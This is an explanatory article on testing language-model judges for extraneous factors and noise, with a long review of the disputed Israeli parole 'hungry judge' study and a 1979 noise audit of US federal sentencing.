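# Noise Audits and Extraneous-Factor Tests for Language Models Used as Judges

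## What a language-model judge does, and what should not affect its verdict

An LLM judge is a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to prompts) used to score, compare or decide on material. The material is often another model's answer to a question, but it can also be a pupil's solution, a chat transcript or the documents in a dispute. Two kinds of test help show how far to trust the verdicts. An extraneous-factor test checks whether something that should not matter, such as which of two answers comes first, changes the verdict. In a noise audit, several judges independently decide the same cases, and researchers measure how much the verdicts differ and where the differences come from.

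*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using language models as judges. Chatbots' answers to open-ended questions could not be graded against an answer key, and human raters were slow and expensive. The study found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. That rate is encouraging, but it does not show which features of an answer affected GPT-4's choices.

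### Pairwise and pointwise judging

In pairwise judging, the model sees a question and two answers and picks the better one, or declares a tie. The instruction can be short, such as "Compare two responses to the same user question and decide which is better," from a prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026).

Zheng and colleagues give an example of a judge's output. A user asked what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds, and then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. Assistant A repeated variations on "increasing the money supply". Assistant B wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 chose B as "more helpful, relevant, and detailed". Few people would dispute that choice, but GPT-4 also called B's answer accurate, although B had written that the bond purchases may push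 up rates on mortgages and car loans, and such purchases normally push them down. A judge can reach a defensible verdict and explain it poorly, so it is safer to test verdicts by changing the input than by reading the explanations.

In pointwise judging, the model scores a single answer without seeing any others. The pointwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and requires a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation, so the entire verdict might be "72". Other pointwise judges return only pass or fail.

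Pairwise judging becomes impractical with many contestants because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of contestants (10 models make 45 pairs, 100 models make 4,950). Pointwise judging needs fewer judgments, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between two answers and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when someone replaces the judge model. A pairwise prompt also has to put one answer first, and this order may affect the verdict. Researchers check for this with a swap test, in which the model judges the same two answers twice with their positions exchanged.

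### Where these judges work now

Leaderboards are the most visible use of language-model judges. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, combines nine evaluations. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, language models do at least part of the grading in five of them, which carry 60% of the index's weight. For AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects, models compare pairs of submissions. For GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, a model checks an answer against one criterion at a time, without seeing the source document or the contestant's name. Companies also use language-model judges widely in their own work. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites hundreds of documented deployments.

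Developers also train models on verdicts. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists learning from AI feedback among the applications of pairwise judging. A judge picks the better of two answers, and the developer trains a model towards the winners. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pointwise scores are also used for training rewards, rubric-based grading and feedback to students. An irrelevant preference probably does more harm in training than it does by misplacing a model on a leaderboard, because the new model can learn the preference.

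Safety researchers use LLM judges to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tests a range of models on real conversations between people and AI companions. Its review of earlier safety work found that most studies used a single model as judge, usually to show that a new method worked, and left the consistency of the judges "largely underexamined".

Language models are still being tried out in dispute resolution. *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced that the American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, had opened its tool to construction disputes that have two parties and no live hearing, provided both parties opt in. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the model summarises the claims and evidence, the parties correct the summaries, and the model then analyses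 the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the draft. The adjudicator, meaning the human or model whose verdict settles the case, is therefore still a person. As of March 2026 the tool had not produced its first award, according to the law firm report Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so there was no record of how its drafts fare in live cases. The American Arbitration Association (2026) also has a companion product that offers one side of a dispute a non-binding, simulated decision generated by the model. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, as Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported.

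### What counts as extraneous

An extraneous factor is a feature of the case or its presentation that should not change the verdict under the stated standard of judgment. A feature that is extraneous under one standard can be relevant under another.

Whether length should affect the verdict depends on the standard the judge is applying. Suppose the question is "What is 17 times 24?" and one answer is "408", while the other is a page of working that ends in 408. If the standard is correctness, the two answers are equal and length is extraneous. But a judge asked which answer is more helpful to a child learning multiplication may well be right to prefer the page of working.

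Real prompts differ in which of these standards they set, and the differences are easy to miss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample pointwise prompt that asks for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and a pairwise one that replaces clarity with "depth of explanation". A developer who switched from the first to the second would give longer answers a legitimate advantage, perhaps without meaning to. Artificial Analysis has models compare AA-Briefcase submissions for analytical quality and, separately, for presentation. Good formatting should matter a great deal to the presentation verdict but should not affect the one on analytical quality.

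A tester therefore has to decide on the standard before choosing what to vary. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes this step explicit by recording, for every change it makes to the material, whether the verdict should stay the same or move in a particular direction. In the paper's demonstration, the planning software left changes of length out of the "stay the same" group because the rubric (the list of grading criteria) gave credit for depth. It included changes in the order of the rubric's criteria, which no sensible standard would count.

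The second group of changes, those that should affect the verdict, is needed because a judge that gave everything the same mark would pass every test for extraneous factors. Hassell and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, decide whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. Irrelevant changes altered fewer than 4% of its verdicts, but when the tool made solutions worse, the verdict changed only about one time in ten.

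### Bias and noise

Suppose an essay deserves 60 points out of 100, and an LLM judge scores it three times, giving 62, 64 and 66. The errors are +2, +4 and +6.

Bias is error that goes in the same direction on average. Its size is the average error, which here is 4. Noise is unwanted variation among verdicts on the same case. The average squared distance of the errors from the average error is noise², and its square root is the noise. The mean squared error, the usual measure of total error, is the average of the squared errors.

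| Score | Error | Error² | Distance from average error | Distance² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | +2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| 64 | +4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 66 | +6 | 36 | +2 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4** | **18.67** | **0** | **2.67** |

The three quantities fit together exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

18.67 = 16 + 2.67

This holds for any set of errors. Each error is the average error *b* plus a remainder *d*, so its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². The remainders sum to zero, so the middle term averages to zero, leaving *b*² plus the average of *d*². The averages here divide by three, the number of verdicts. Statisticians estimating the spread of a larger population from a sample divide by one less than the number of verdicts, which would make the equality inexact. Squaring is essential because the average size of the three errors, ignoring sign, is 4, the same as the bias, and so does not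 reflect the noise.

In this example, bias accounts for about 86% of the total error. The average of the three scores is 64, which is steadier than a single score but still 4 points too high, and more runs of the same judge would not correct that. If the scores had been 58, 60 and 62, the noise would have been the same but the bias would have been zero, and averaging would have been the right remedy.

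Measuring bias requires a correct value, or a stand-in for one. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of models that rate how relevant a passage is to a search query, measures bias as the model's label minus a human's label, averaged over many passages. Any error in the human labels ends up in the estimate of the model's bias. Noise can be measured without a correct value, because the scores 62, 64 and 66 are equally spread out whatever the essay deserves. A noise audit can therefore cover questions where nobody knows the right answer, such as how long a prison sentence should be. It can also trace the variation to its sources: judges who are harsher on average (level noise), judges who rank the cases differently (pattern noise), and a single judge who varies from one occasion to the next (occasion noise).

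An extraneous factor can produce bias or noise, depending on how it is distributed across cases. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, and one company's model always comes first, the judge is biased towards that company. If a coin toss decides the order, the same preference helps each side about equally often and becomes noise. Artificial Analysis randomises the order of submissions in one of its pairwise evaluations for this reason, and Zheng and colleagues note that the method can work well at large scale. It would do little for the parties in an arbitration, because they get only one verdict and the errors can't average out.

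### Observing a feature and changing it

To find out whether a feature matters, researchers can observe whether it correlates with certain verdicts, or they can intervene by changing only that feature and having the judge decide again.

Observation takes less work than an experiment, but its results are easier to misread. Car accidents are more common on days when more people carry umbrellas, because rain both brings out umbrellas and makes roads slippery. Rain is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the thing under test and the outcome and so can produce a false effect. Handing out umbrellas on a dry day would show that they do not cause accidents. With LLM judges, the strength of the model that wrote an answer can be a confounder. If stronger models write answers that are both longer and better, a judge that scores only quality will appear to favour length.

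Studies of length have used both observation and intervention. Norman and colleagues used observation, computing for each of 21 judges the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for every judge, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Zheng and colleagues intervened by padding 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original. Of their three judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

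These two results measure different things, so they cannot establish that the problem went away between 2023 and 2026, though it may largely have done so. A correlation mixes the judge's response to length with the effects of everything else that varies with length. If the long answers in a collection tend to ramble, a judge that favors length could still show a correlation near zero. The padding experiment isolates length better, but not perfectly, because it made the answers repetitive as well as long. Swapping the positions of two answers comes closer to isolating a single factor, because every word of both answers stays the same.

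Even a clean intervention needs a comparison, because a judge may change its verdict when its input stays the same. In the demonstration by Hassell and colleagues, reordering the rubric's criteria changed 15.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts, while repeating the original input changed 4.0%. That 4.0% is the baseline flip rate, and only the excess over it is evidence that the order of the criteria mattered.

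Researchers who study human judges were the first to examine whether irrelevant circumstances change verdicts and how much verdicts on the same case differ. Both questions are hard to test on people, because a person who decides the same case twice may remember the first decision, and real courts can seldom rerun a case with one detail changed. A language model keeps nothing from an earlier call unless the operator supplies it, so a researcher can submit the same case hundreds of times. Norman and colleagues ran each item three to five times in both orders, and turned off the storage of earlier replies so that each run produced a new verdict. They point out that repetition alone would not expose a judge that always chose the first answer, since it would agree with itself perfectly on every rerun. Only swapping the answers' positions would reveal the bias.

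## The Israeli parole study and the dispute over case order

The best-known evidence that an irrelevant circumstance can change a legal decision comes from parole hearings in Israel. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none at the end, and about 65% again after a food break. Popular accounts attributed the pattern to hunger, and some writers now cite it as a reason to let AI decide cases. Other researchers have disputed the finding since the year it was published. Their objections matter for tests of both human and model judges because they show how a fair judge could produce a similar pattern.

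### What the study found

The researchers collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges presided over two parole boards, which served four major prisons and handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Most of the rulings (78%) were on parole itself, and the rest concerned changes to a prisoner's or parolee's conditions, such as the removal of a tracking device. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. A late-morning snack and lunch split the day into three sessions, and the judge chose when to take these breaks.

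The judges granted 36% of requests overall, but the share granted fell steeply within each session. All eight judges granted a larger share of the first three requests in a session than of the last three.

Danziger and colleagues tentatively explained the fall by mental depletion, the theory that making decisions uses up a limited mental resource, which rest or food restores. Refusing a request leaves the prisoner's situation unchanged, so a depleted judge might refuse because it is easier. Consistent with this theory, favourable rulings took longer (7.37 minutes on average, against 5.21 for unfavourable ones) and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long. But the researchers did not measure the judges' fatigue, hunger or mood, and acknowledged that they could not separate the effects of eating and resting.

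They also fitted a logistic regression, which relates the odds of a grant (the chance of a grant divided by the chance of a refusal) to several factors at once. The model controlled for each judge's general leniency, the seriousness of the crime, the months served, previous imprisonments, the availability of a rehabilitation programme, and the prisoner's sex and ethnicity. The odds for the first case after lunch were about 18 times those for a case beyond the third in that session. For the first case after the morning snack, the ratio was about 3. Apart from these differences, the odds fell by 7 or 8% with each case of the day. Only six of the nine early slots (three in each session) had a positive effect that was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the third slot after lunch had a slightly negative one.

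All of this depends on how the cases came to be in that order. If prisoners with weak cases tended to appear late, approvals would fall during a session even if position had no effect on the judge. The researchers gave several reasons to treat the order as arbitrary:

- The judge chose when to stop without knowing the details of the next case, which a clerk supplied only when the prisoner appeared.
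- With rare exceptions, the order followed the arrival times of the prisoners' attorneys. They waited in a room from which they could not see the hearings, and left by a different door, so they could not learn that early slots were better.
- The recorded characteristics of prisoners hardly changed with position. The first three and last three cases of a session had almost the same average number of previous imprisonments (1.91 and 1.95). Offences were slightly more serious in the early cases, which should have made early grants rarer.

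They also considered whether judges had a daily quota of grants and refused everyone after filling it. A quota would make a judge who had already granted many requests less likely to grant the next, but in the regression, such judges were more likely to grant it.

### Objections to the case order

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied within months in a letter to the same journal, *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011). They had interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a panel judge, who told them that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Within a session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. They succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Lawyers with several clients chose the order of their own cases, so they could put the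 strongest first.

The original regression had no variable for legal representation. This is a serious omission because, by the researchers' own account, a prisoner's place in the queue depended on when their attorney arrived, so something else must have determined the place of prisoners without attorneys. But representation can't explain the whole result. Even if every represented prisoner had gone first and every unrepresented one last, the approval rate would have fallen from 35% to 15%, a third of the reported drop. The rest would have to come from differences within the two groups, which lawyers' choices about their own clients could have produced, or from something else.

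Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also objected that the study had counted deferrals as refusals. Deferrals made up 48.4% of the "reject" category, or about 31% of all rulings. The board usually took these cases up again about a month later. The judges granted about 52% of the requests they settled. Danziger and colleagues had grouped deferrals with refusals because both keep the prisoner in prison for the time being. Grouping them suits a test of whether judges drift towards the status quo, but a judge may defer a case because a document or an expert opinion is missing, and such cases could cluster at one end of the day for administrative reasons.

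In their published reply, the original researchers reported that the downward trend persisted when they controlled for representation. They did not report whether it was as steep as before, as Glöckner (2016) pointed out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, so it could have been much smaller.

### How a fair judge can produce a falling curve

Glöckner then simulated a judge who was unaffected by a case's position and heard cases in random order. Approvals still fell steeply during each session because favourable rulings took longer.

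Suppose, for example, that half of all prisoners deserve parole and the judge decides every case correctly. Each grant takes 8 minutes and each refusal takes 4. A session can last up to 12 minutes, and if the next case won't fit into the time left, the judge takes a break and hears it first in the next session.

If the session opens with a grant, 4 minutes remain. A refusal still fits, but a grant has to wait. If the session opens with two refusals, 4 minutes again remain, and again only a refusal fits. Over many sessions, the results settle at these values:

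| Position in session | Sessions with a case in this position | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 71% |
| Second | 64% | 22% |
| Third | 7% | 0% |

The judge grants exactly half of all requests and makes no mistakes, yet the approval rate falls from 71% to zero and recovers after every break. The judge moved the long cases, which end in grants, from late positions to the first position after a break, leaving too few grants late in the session and too many at the start. In selective dropout like this, cases with one kind of outcome are less likely to remain in the sample at later positions.

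Glöckner's simulation used the average times from the parole study and let individual cases vary around them. With 15 minutes left, nearly any case fits. With 5 minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases fit, but 46% of unfavourable ones do. Since 36% of all cases are favourable, their share among those that still fit is

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

A fair judge who starts only cases that fit in the time left in the session therefore goes from granting 36% of requests to about 13%. Sessions vary in how many cases they include, so the effect also spreads to earlier positions. The simulated curves resembled the published one in shape and size.

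The size of the artefact depends strongly on how much case lengths vary. The 12% and 46% figures match bell-shaped (normal) distributions with a standard deviation of about two minutes. The parole study recorded standard deviations of about five minutes, so many favourable cases were short and many unfavourable ones were long. With that spread, about 32% of favourable and 48% of unfavourable cases would fit into five minutes, and about 27% of the cases that fit would be grants. A normal distribution that wide includes some impossible negative times, but a Weibull distribution, a skewed shape that Glöckner also tried, gives about 26%. The mechanism still produces an artefact with the recorded spread, but a smaller one than the five-minute example suggests.

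The simulated judge also needs some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues had said that judges knew nothing about the next case in advance. Glöckner replied that a rough guess would be enough, and that a judge or clerk might make one from the thickness of the file, the kind of request or the presence of a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues had also checked whether the type of case a judge had just decided predicted a break, and found that it did not. But the proposed mechanism depends on the next case, which this check did not examine.

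### What happens when the end of the session is missing

Glöckner also simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops after the case that runs past the time limit. When the analysis included every case and rulings were independent, the false decline disappeared. It came back when the analysis left out the last 5% of cases in each session and each ruling was weakly correlated with the one before.

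The same invented cases show why. Suppose the judge now stops after whichever case takes the session past 10 minutes. The possible sessions are grant–grant, grant–refusal, refusal–grant, refusal–refusal–grant and refusal–refusal–refusal. With every case included, the approval rate is 50% at each position. If an analyst deletes the last case of every session, only sessions that began with two refusals still have a second case, so the approval rate at the second position drops from 50% to zero. This example is extreme because it removes far more than 5% of the cases. In Glöckner's simulation, the drop was about 15 percentage points, much smaller than the drop with foresight.

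This may not apply to the parole study. Danziger and colleagues wrote that their graph used the first 95% of the data from each session, because few sessions reached the latest positions. Glöckner took this to mean that they had cut the end off each day's sessions. They may instead have pooled all the days and cut the graph off beyond a certain position, which would shorten the curve without changing the rest of it. Their supplement fits the second reading better. It reports that the drop shrank from 65 percentage points to about 45 when only 80% of the cases in each session were used. Cutting more off the end of every individual session should have made the false decline steeper.

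The supplement's figure also bears on the fall to "nearly zero" that people quote from the study. That fall is based on the last positions in the graph, which few sessions reached. Over the part of the session that contains most of the cases, the approval rate fell to roughly 20%.

### Whether the effect is too large to be fatigue

Another reason for doubt is the sheer size of the reported effect. Psychologists often express effects as *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, and by convention call 0.8 large. To convert a change in approval rates, one takes the ratio of the odds before and after, and multiplies its natural logarithm by √3/π, or about 0.55. Glöckner used a fall from 65% to 5%:

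- odds at the start: 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86
- odds at the end: 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053
- odds ratio: about 35
- *d* = ln(35) × 0.55 ≈ 1.96

Laboratory studies of mental depletion have found no effect close to this size. Glöckner cites a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. After correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, its estimates ranged from −0.10 to 0.25. A replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants found an effect of 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

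Parole board members also did not report the effect, though one of nearly two standard deviations should be obvious to people who see it three times a day. Danziger and colleagues asked 16 members to choose among three descriptions of how rulings related to case order. Fifteen said there was no relation, one chose a rising trend, and nobody chose the falling trend that the study had found. The researchers called this surprising "at first blush" and suggested that the drop was less dramatic in most sessions than in their graph.

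The size of the effect is a good reason to suspect that something other than depletion contributed, but it doesn't show what. A full day of real hearings may be more tiring than a short laboratory task. The effect size also depends on the endpoint chosen. If the approval rate falls from 65% to 20%, as the supplement suggests for most of the session, *d* is about 1.1, which is very large but not unheard of.

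### A direct test of the depletion explanation

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who edited the parole paper for the journal, wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that hunger and fatigue probably both played a role. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) noted in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion* that the original researchers had suggested depletion without testing it. They also noted that, under this theory, if granting parole takes more mental effort than refusing it, a judge who has just granted a request should be more depleted than one who has just refused, and so less likely to grant the next request.

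They reanalysed all 1,112 rulings, assuming the cases were heard in random order. In their main model, each case already decided in the session multiplied the odds of a grant by about 0.66, and each earlier grant multiplied them by a further 1.43. A refusal therefore lowered the next prisoner's odds by about a third and a grant by only about 6%, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts.

The model assumed that all eight judges tired at the same rate. If some tire more slowly, a judge who has already granted many requests is more likely to be one of them, so earlier grants can appear to encourage later ones when they do not. When Daljord and colleagues let the judges differ, the average effect of earlier grants shrank by about half. Two judges' records still clearly contradicted the theory, one judge's record fitted all its predictions, and the other five were inconclusive.

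This result counts against one specific explanation of why approvals fell. Ordinary tiredness could still explain the fall, since it need not depend on what the judge has just decided, but Daljord and colleagues point out that such a loose theory could also have explained a rise. We would also expect runs of similar rulings if the boards heard similar prisoners together, such as those from the same prison or with the same good lawyer. The result therefore fits the critics' account of the case order at least as well as it fits fatigue.

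### New rulings from the same parole system

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) is the most substantial defence of the original finding. Two of its four authors had worked on the 2011 study, so it is not an independent replication, but it uses newly collected data on 804 rulings on new parole requests from 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. The approval rate fell from about 60% early in a session to around 30% late in it. With controls for the judge, the prisoner and the presence of a lawyer, each later position lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.3. By the conversion used above, a fall from 60% to 30% is a *d* of about 0.7, roughly a third of the figure that made the original finding look implausible.

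Meier and colleagues answered the objection about deferrals by excluding deferrals from the analysis. They got similar results when they counted deferrals as refusals instead. To test for grouping by prison, they controlled for the prisoner's prison in the cases where they knew it, and the estimates barely changed.

The critics were right that prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer, the only one of 12 characteristics that varied clearly with position. But the new data suggest that this matters much less than the critics thought. Prisoners in the first three positions were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than the rest, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives a difference in approvals of only about 3 points. Meier and colleagues also reweighted the data to remove the imbalance, and analysed represented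 and unrepresented prisoners separately. Neither step overturned the result.

They tested Glöckner's explanation in several ways. If judges put off long cases until after the break, cases at the start of a session should take longer than cases at the end. The data showed no such trend, but the test was weak. The estimated change was 0.04 minutes per position with a standard error of 0.16, so the data are compatible with cases becoming almost three minutes shorter over ten positions. More persuasively, the decline remained when they dropped the last five minutes of each session. It shrank but did not vanish when they dropped the first three or the last three cases. They concluded that judges aiming for a certain session length were unlikely to be the main reason for the decline.

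It is still unclear who decided the order of cases, and how. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the Israel Prison Service set the order at random, with some changes when lawyers or prison vans arrived late. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's interviewees had said that the order was not random and depended on prisoners' prisons and lawyers. The 2011 paper had said that it depended on when the attorneys arrived. These accounts may describe different boards or different years, or people may have used "random" to mean that nobody deliberately arranged the cases. An order that nobody arranged can still differ from one drawn by lot, because prisoners who come by van will tend to arrive with others from the same prison.

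Another of the paper's findings gives some reason for caution. Meier and colleagues mainly wanted to learn whether early release makes prisoners more or less likely to return to prison, and they used position in the session as a kind of lottery for parole. Prisoners who appeared later returned to prison more often, so the researchers inferred that early release prevents reoffending. But the same pattern would arise if riskier prisoners appeared later, and those prisoners would also be refused parole more often. For prisoners whose parole depended on their position, release lowered the chance of returning by an estimated 64 percentage points, a very large effect in a sample where 42% returned overall. The standard error was 26 points, so the true figure could be far smaller. Still, an estimate this high is what one might see if late cases differed in ways that the controls missed. The researchers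 calculated that hidden differences would have to be more than three times as important as the recorded ones to explain away the link between position and parole, but this is reassuring only if the recorded characteristics are a good guide to the hidden ones.

Approvals in these hearings probably fell as sessions went on, but by much less than the famous graph suggests. It is uncertain how much of the fall was due to a case's position in the session, and there is little evidence that hunger or depletion caused it.

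### Other studies of order and mood

Better evidence on the order of cases comes from US asylum courts. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue studied judges who were randomly assigned cases within each court and generally heard them in the order of filing, which left lawyers and officials much less room to sort cases by strength. According to a summary by Daljord and colleagues, a judge who had just granted asylum was less likely to grant it in the next case. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other outcome due. Loan officers and baseball umpires showed the same tendency.

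This effect differs from the one in the Israeli hearings, where a grant made another grant more likely. Judges in general also do not seem to become harsher as the day goes on. Meier and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ori Plonsky and others in which asylum judges, who heard up to five cases a day, were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. The order of cases can affect human judges, but the direction of the effect seems to depend on the setting, so one cannot apply a correction from one court to another.

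Meier and colleagues also cite studies in which judges ruled more harshly after losing sleep when daylight saving time began, on hot days, and after their college football team lost. Holger Spamann, a law professor at Harvard, reanalysed the sleep and temperature studies. In *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?* (2018), he found that the sleep effect depended on questionable choices about which sentences to include and how to transform their lengths. In later years, sentences on the Mondays after the clock change were shorter on average. In *No, Judges Are Not Influenced by Outdoor Temperature (or Other Weather)* (2022), he found coding and data errors in the temperature study. Correcting them removed about two-thirds of the estimated effect, and a much larger sample reversed its direction.

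Both original studies had an advantage over the parole study, since nobody schedules court cases according to the next day's temperature. They failed because of how the researchers had selected and processed the data. A random or near-random circumstance therefore does not guarantee a sound result.

### The design faults

The first fault in the parole study was that nobody had randomized the order of cases. The researchers had to argue that the procedure made the order effectively random, and fourteen years later people who knew the procedure were still giving incompatible accounts of it. Tests of language models can avoid this problem because the tester can shuffle the cases.

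The second problem was outcome-dependent stopping. The judge decided when each session ended, and grants took longer than refusals, so the verdicts influenced how many cases a session contained and possibly which ones. Fixing the cases and their number before the session starts removes the problem, because every session then contributes one case to every position. Where that is impossible, as in most courts, simulating a fair judge under the same stopping rule shows how much the rule alone would lower the grant rate over a session.

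The published graph added to the confusion by leaving out 5% of the rulings. The omission was described so vaguely that a careful critic read the description in a way the supplement seems to contradict. A graph of all the rulings, with the number of cases at each position, would have shown readers how few sessions the points near zero were based on.

Finally, the controls were too coarse to correct for a case order that might not be random. The study sorted crimes into seven grades of seriousness, and the later control for representation recorded only whether a prisoner had a lawyer. Adjusting for grade does not account for differences between prisoners within the same grade. If a lawyer has two clients with the same grade of offence and number of previous imprisonments, and puts the one with the better prison record first, both regressions would count any difference between their verdicts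 as an effect of position.

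## Noise audits of federal judges and insurance underwriters

Each prisoner in the Israeli hearings went before only one board, so nobody knows what another judge would have decided in the same case. In a noise audit, several judges assess the same case so that their decisions can be compared. Daniel Kahneman and several co-authors popularised the term through their work with companies in the 2010s, but researchers had run much the same kind of test on US federal judges in 1979.

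### Sixteen invented offenders

*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports on interviews with 264 federal district judges. At the time, Congress was considering a commission to write sentencing guidelines, and the Justice Department wanted to know how much sentences depended on the judge. Each judge read 16 hypothetical cases and chose any combination of prison time, supervised time and a fine. In one case, a man aged 18 to 24 with no criminal record had followed others into a bank robbery and pleaded guilty. The robbers took less than $1,000, and a victim was seriously injured.

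The researchers built the cases from seven factors, each with two extreme values:

- the crime (bank robbery or fraud)
- the offender's age (18–24 or 35–64)
- criminal record (none, or 12 arrests and four convictions)
- role (accomplice or principal)
- a guilty plea or a trial
- the amount involved (under $1,000 or over $100,000)
- use of a weapon, in robberies, or membership of a criminal organisation, in frauds

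Seven such factors make 128 combinations, far too many for an interview, so the study used a balanced selection of 16 cases. Half were robberies and half were frauds. Half of the offenders in each group had a long criminal record, so differences in record could not distort a comparison of the two crimes.

Some later accounts of the survey mention 264 judges and others 208. Both numbers come from the article, which describes 264 interviews but gives 208 as the number of judges in its sentencing tables, without explaining the difference. The number of judges in each analysis can be estimated from the sum of squares and mean square reported for the variation between judges, since dividing the first by the second gives one less than the number of judges. Allowing for rounding, the result fits 208 judges for prison terms, but 212 for supervised time and 170 for fines. Each analysis probably used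 only the judges who gave a usable answer in all 16 cases. If the other judges left gaps because they found the cases hard to sentence, the published figures may not represent them well.

### Level noise and pattern noise

A smaller example shows how to divide up the disagreement. Three judges sentence the same three offenders, with these results in years:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
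|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | **4** |
| Case 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | **6** |
| Case 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 | **8** |
| **Average** | **4** | **6** | **8** | **6** |

System noise is the variation among judges who decide the same case. In case 1 the sentences are 2, 0 and 2 years from the case's average, so the average squared distance is 8/3, or 2.67. The same calculation gives 2.00 for case 2 and 4.67 for case 3. The average of the three figures is system noise², 3.11. (All the averages here divide by the number of items, as in the essay example earlier.)

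Some of this variation arises because judge C is harsher than judge A. The judges' average sentences are 4, 6 and 8 years, and their average squared distance from the overall average of 6 is 2.67 (level noise²).

If the judges differed only in harshness, A would always be two years below the case's average, B would match it and C would be two years above. Case 1 fits this exactly. In case 2, the predicted sentences are 4, 6 and 8 years, but A and B both gave 5. In case 3, the predictions are 6, 8 and 10, but A gave 5 and B gave 9. Four of the nine sentences are each one year off, so the average of the nine squared differences, which is pattern noise squared, is 4/9, or about 0.44.

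system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

3.11 = 2.67 + 0.44

The two parts always add up in this way when every judge decides every case. The gap between one sentence and the average for that case is *L* + *P*, where *L* is the judge's average gap over all the cases and *P* is the remainder in this case. Its square is *L*² + 2*LP* + *P*². For any one judge, *L* is constant and the values of *P* sum to zero, so the middle term averages to zero.

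Pattern noise can itself have two causes. Perhaps judge B always takes a harsh view of offenders like the one in case 3, or perhaps B was irritable that afternoon. To find out, the researcher has to bring the case back. If B gives 9 years every time, the extra year is a stable part of B's pattern. If B gives 7 the next time, it looks more like occasion noise. With repeated verdicts, *P* splits into *S*, the judge's average remainder for that case, and *O*, the departure from it on one occasion. The values of *O* sum to zero for each judge and case, so the cross term vanishes again:

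pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The timing of the repeats matters because if B decides all the cases in one sitting while in a bad mood, all of B's sentences will be harsher and the effect of the mood will count as level noise. The same split works for a language model whose scores vary between runs.

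### How much depended on the judge

Clancy and colleagues divided the total variation in the sentences among the cases, the judges and the interaction between them:

| Decision | Case | Judge | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The judge column is level noise. The 34% in the interaction column must all be pattern noise, because the article's detailed table for prison terms counts every difference among the 16 cases in the case column. Disagreement among judges about the same offenders therefore accounted for 55% of the variation in prison terms. The article, however, describes the interaction column as a mixture that includes some variation from combinations of case features (for example, being an accomplice might matter more after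 a guilty plea).

The researchers called the disparity in the decision to imprison "modest", presumably because the judge column shows only 10%. If the interaction column means the same thing for this decision as for the length of the term, noise made up 63% of the variation, a larger share than for length.

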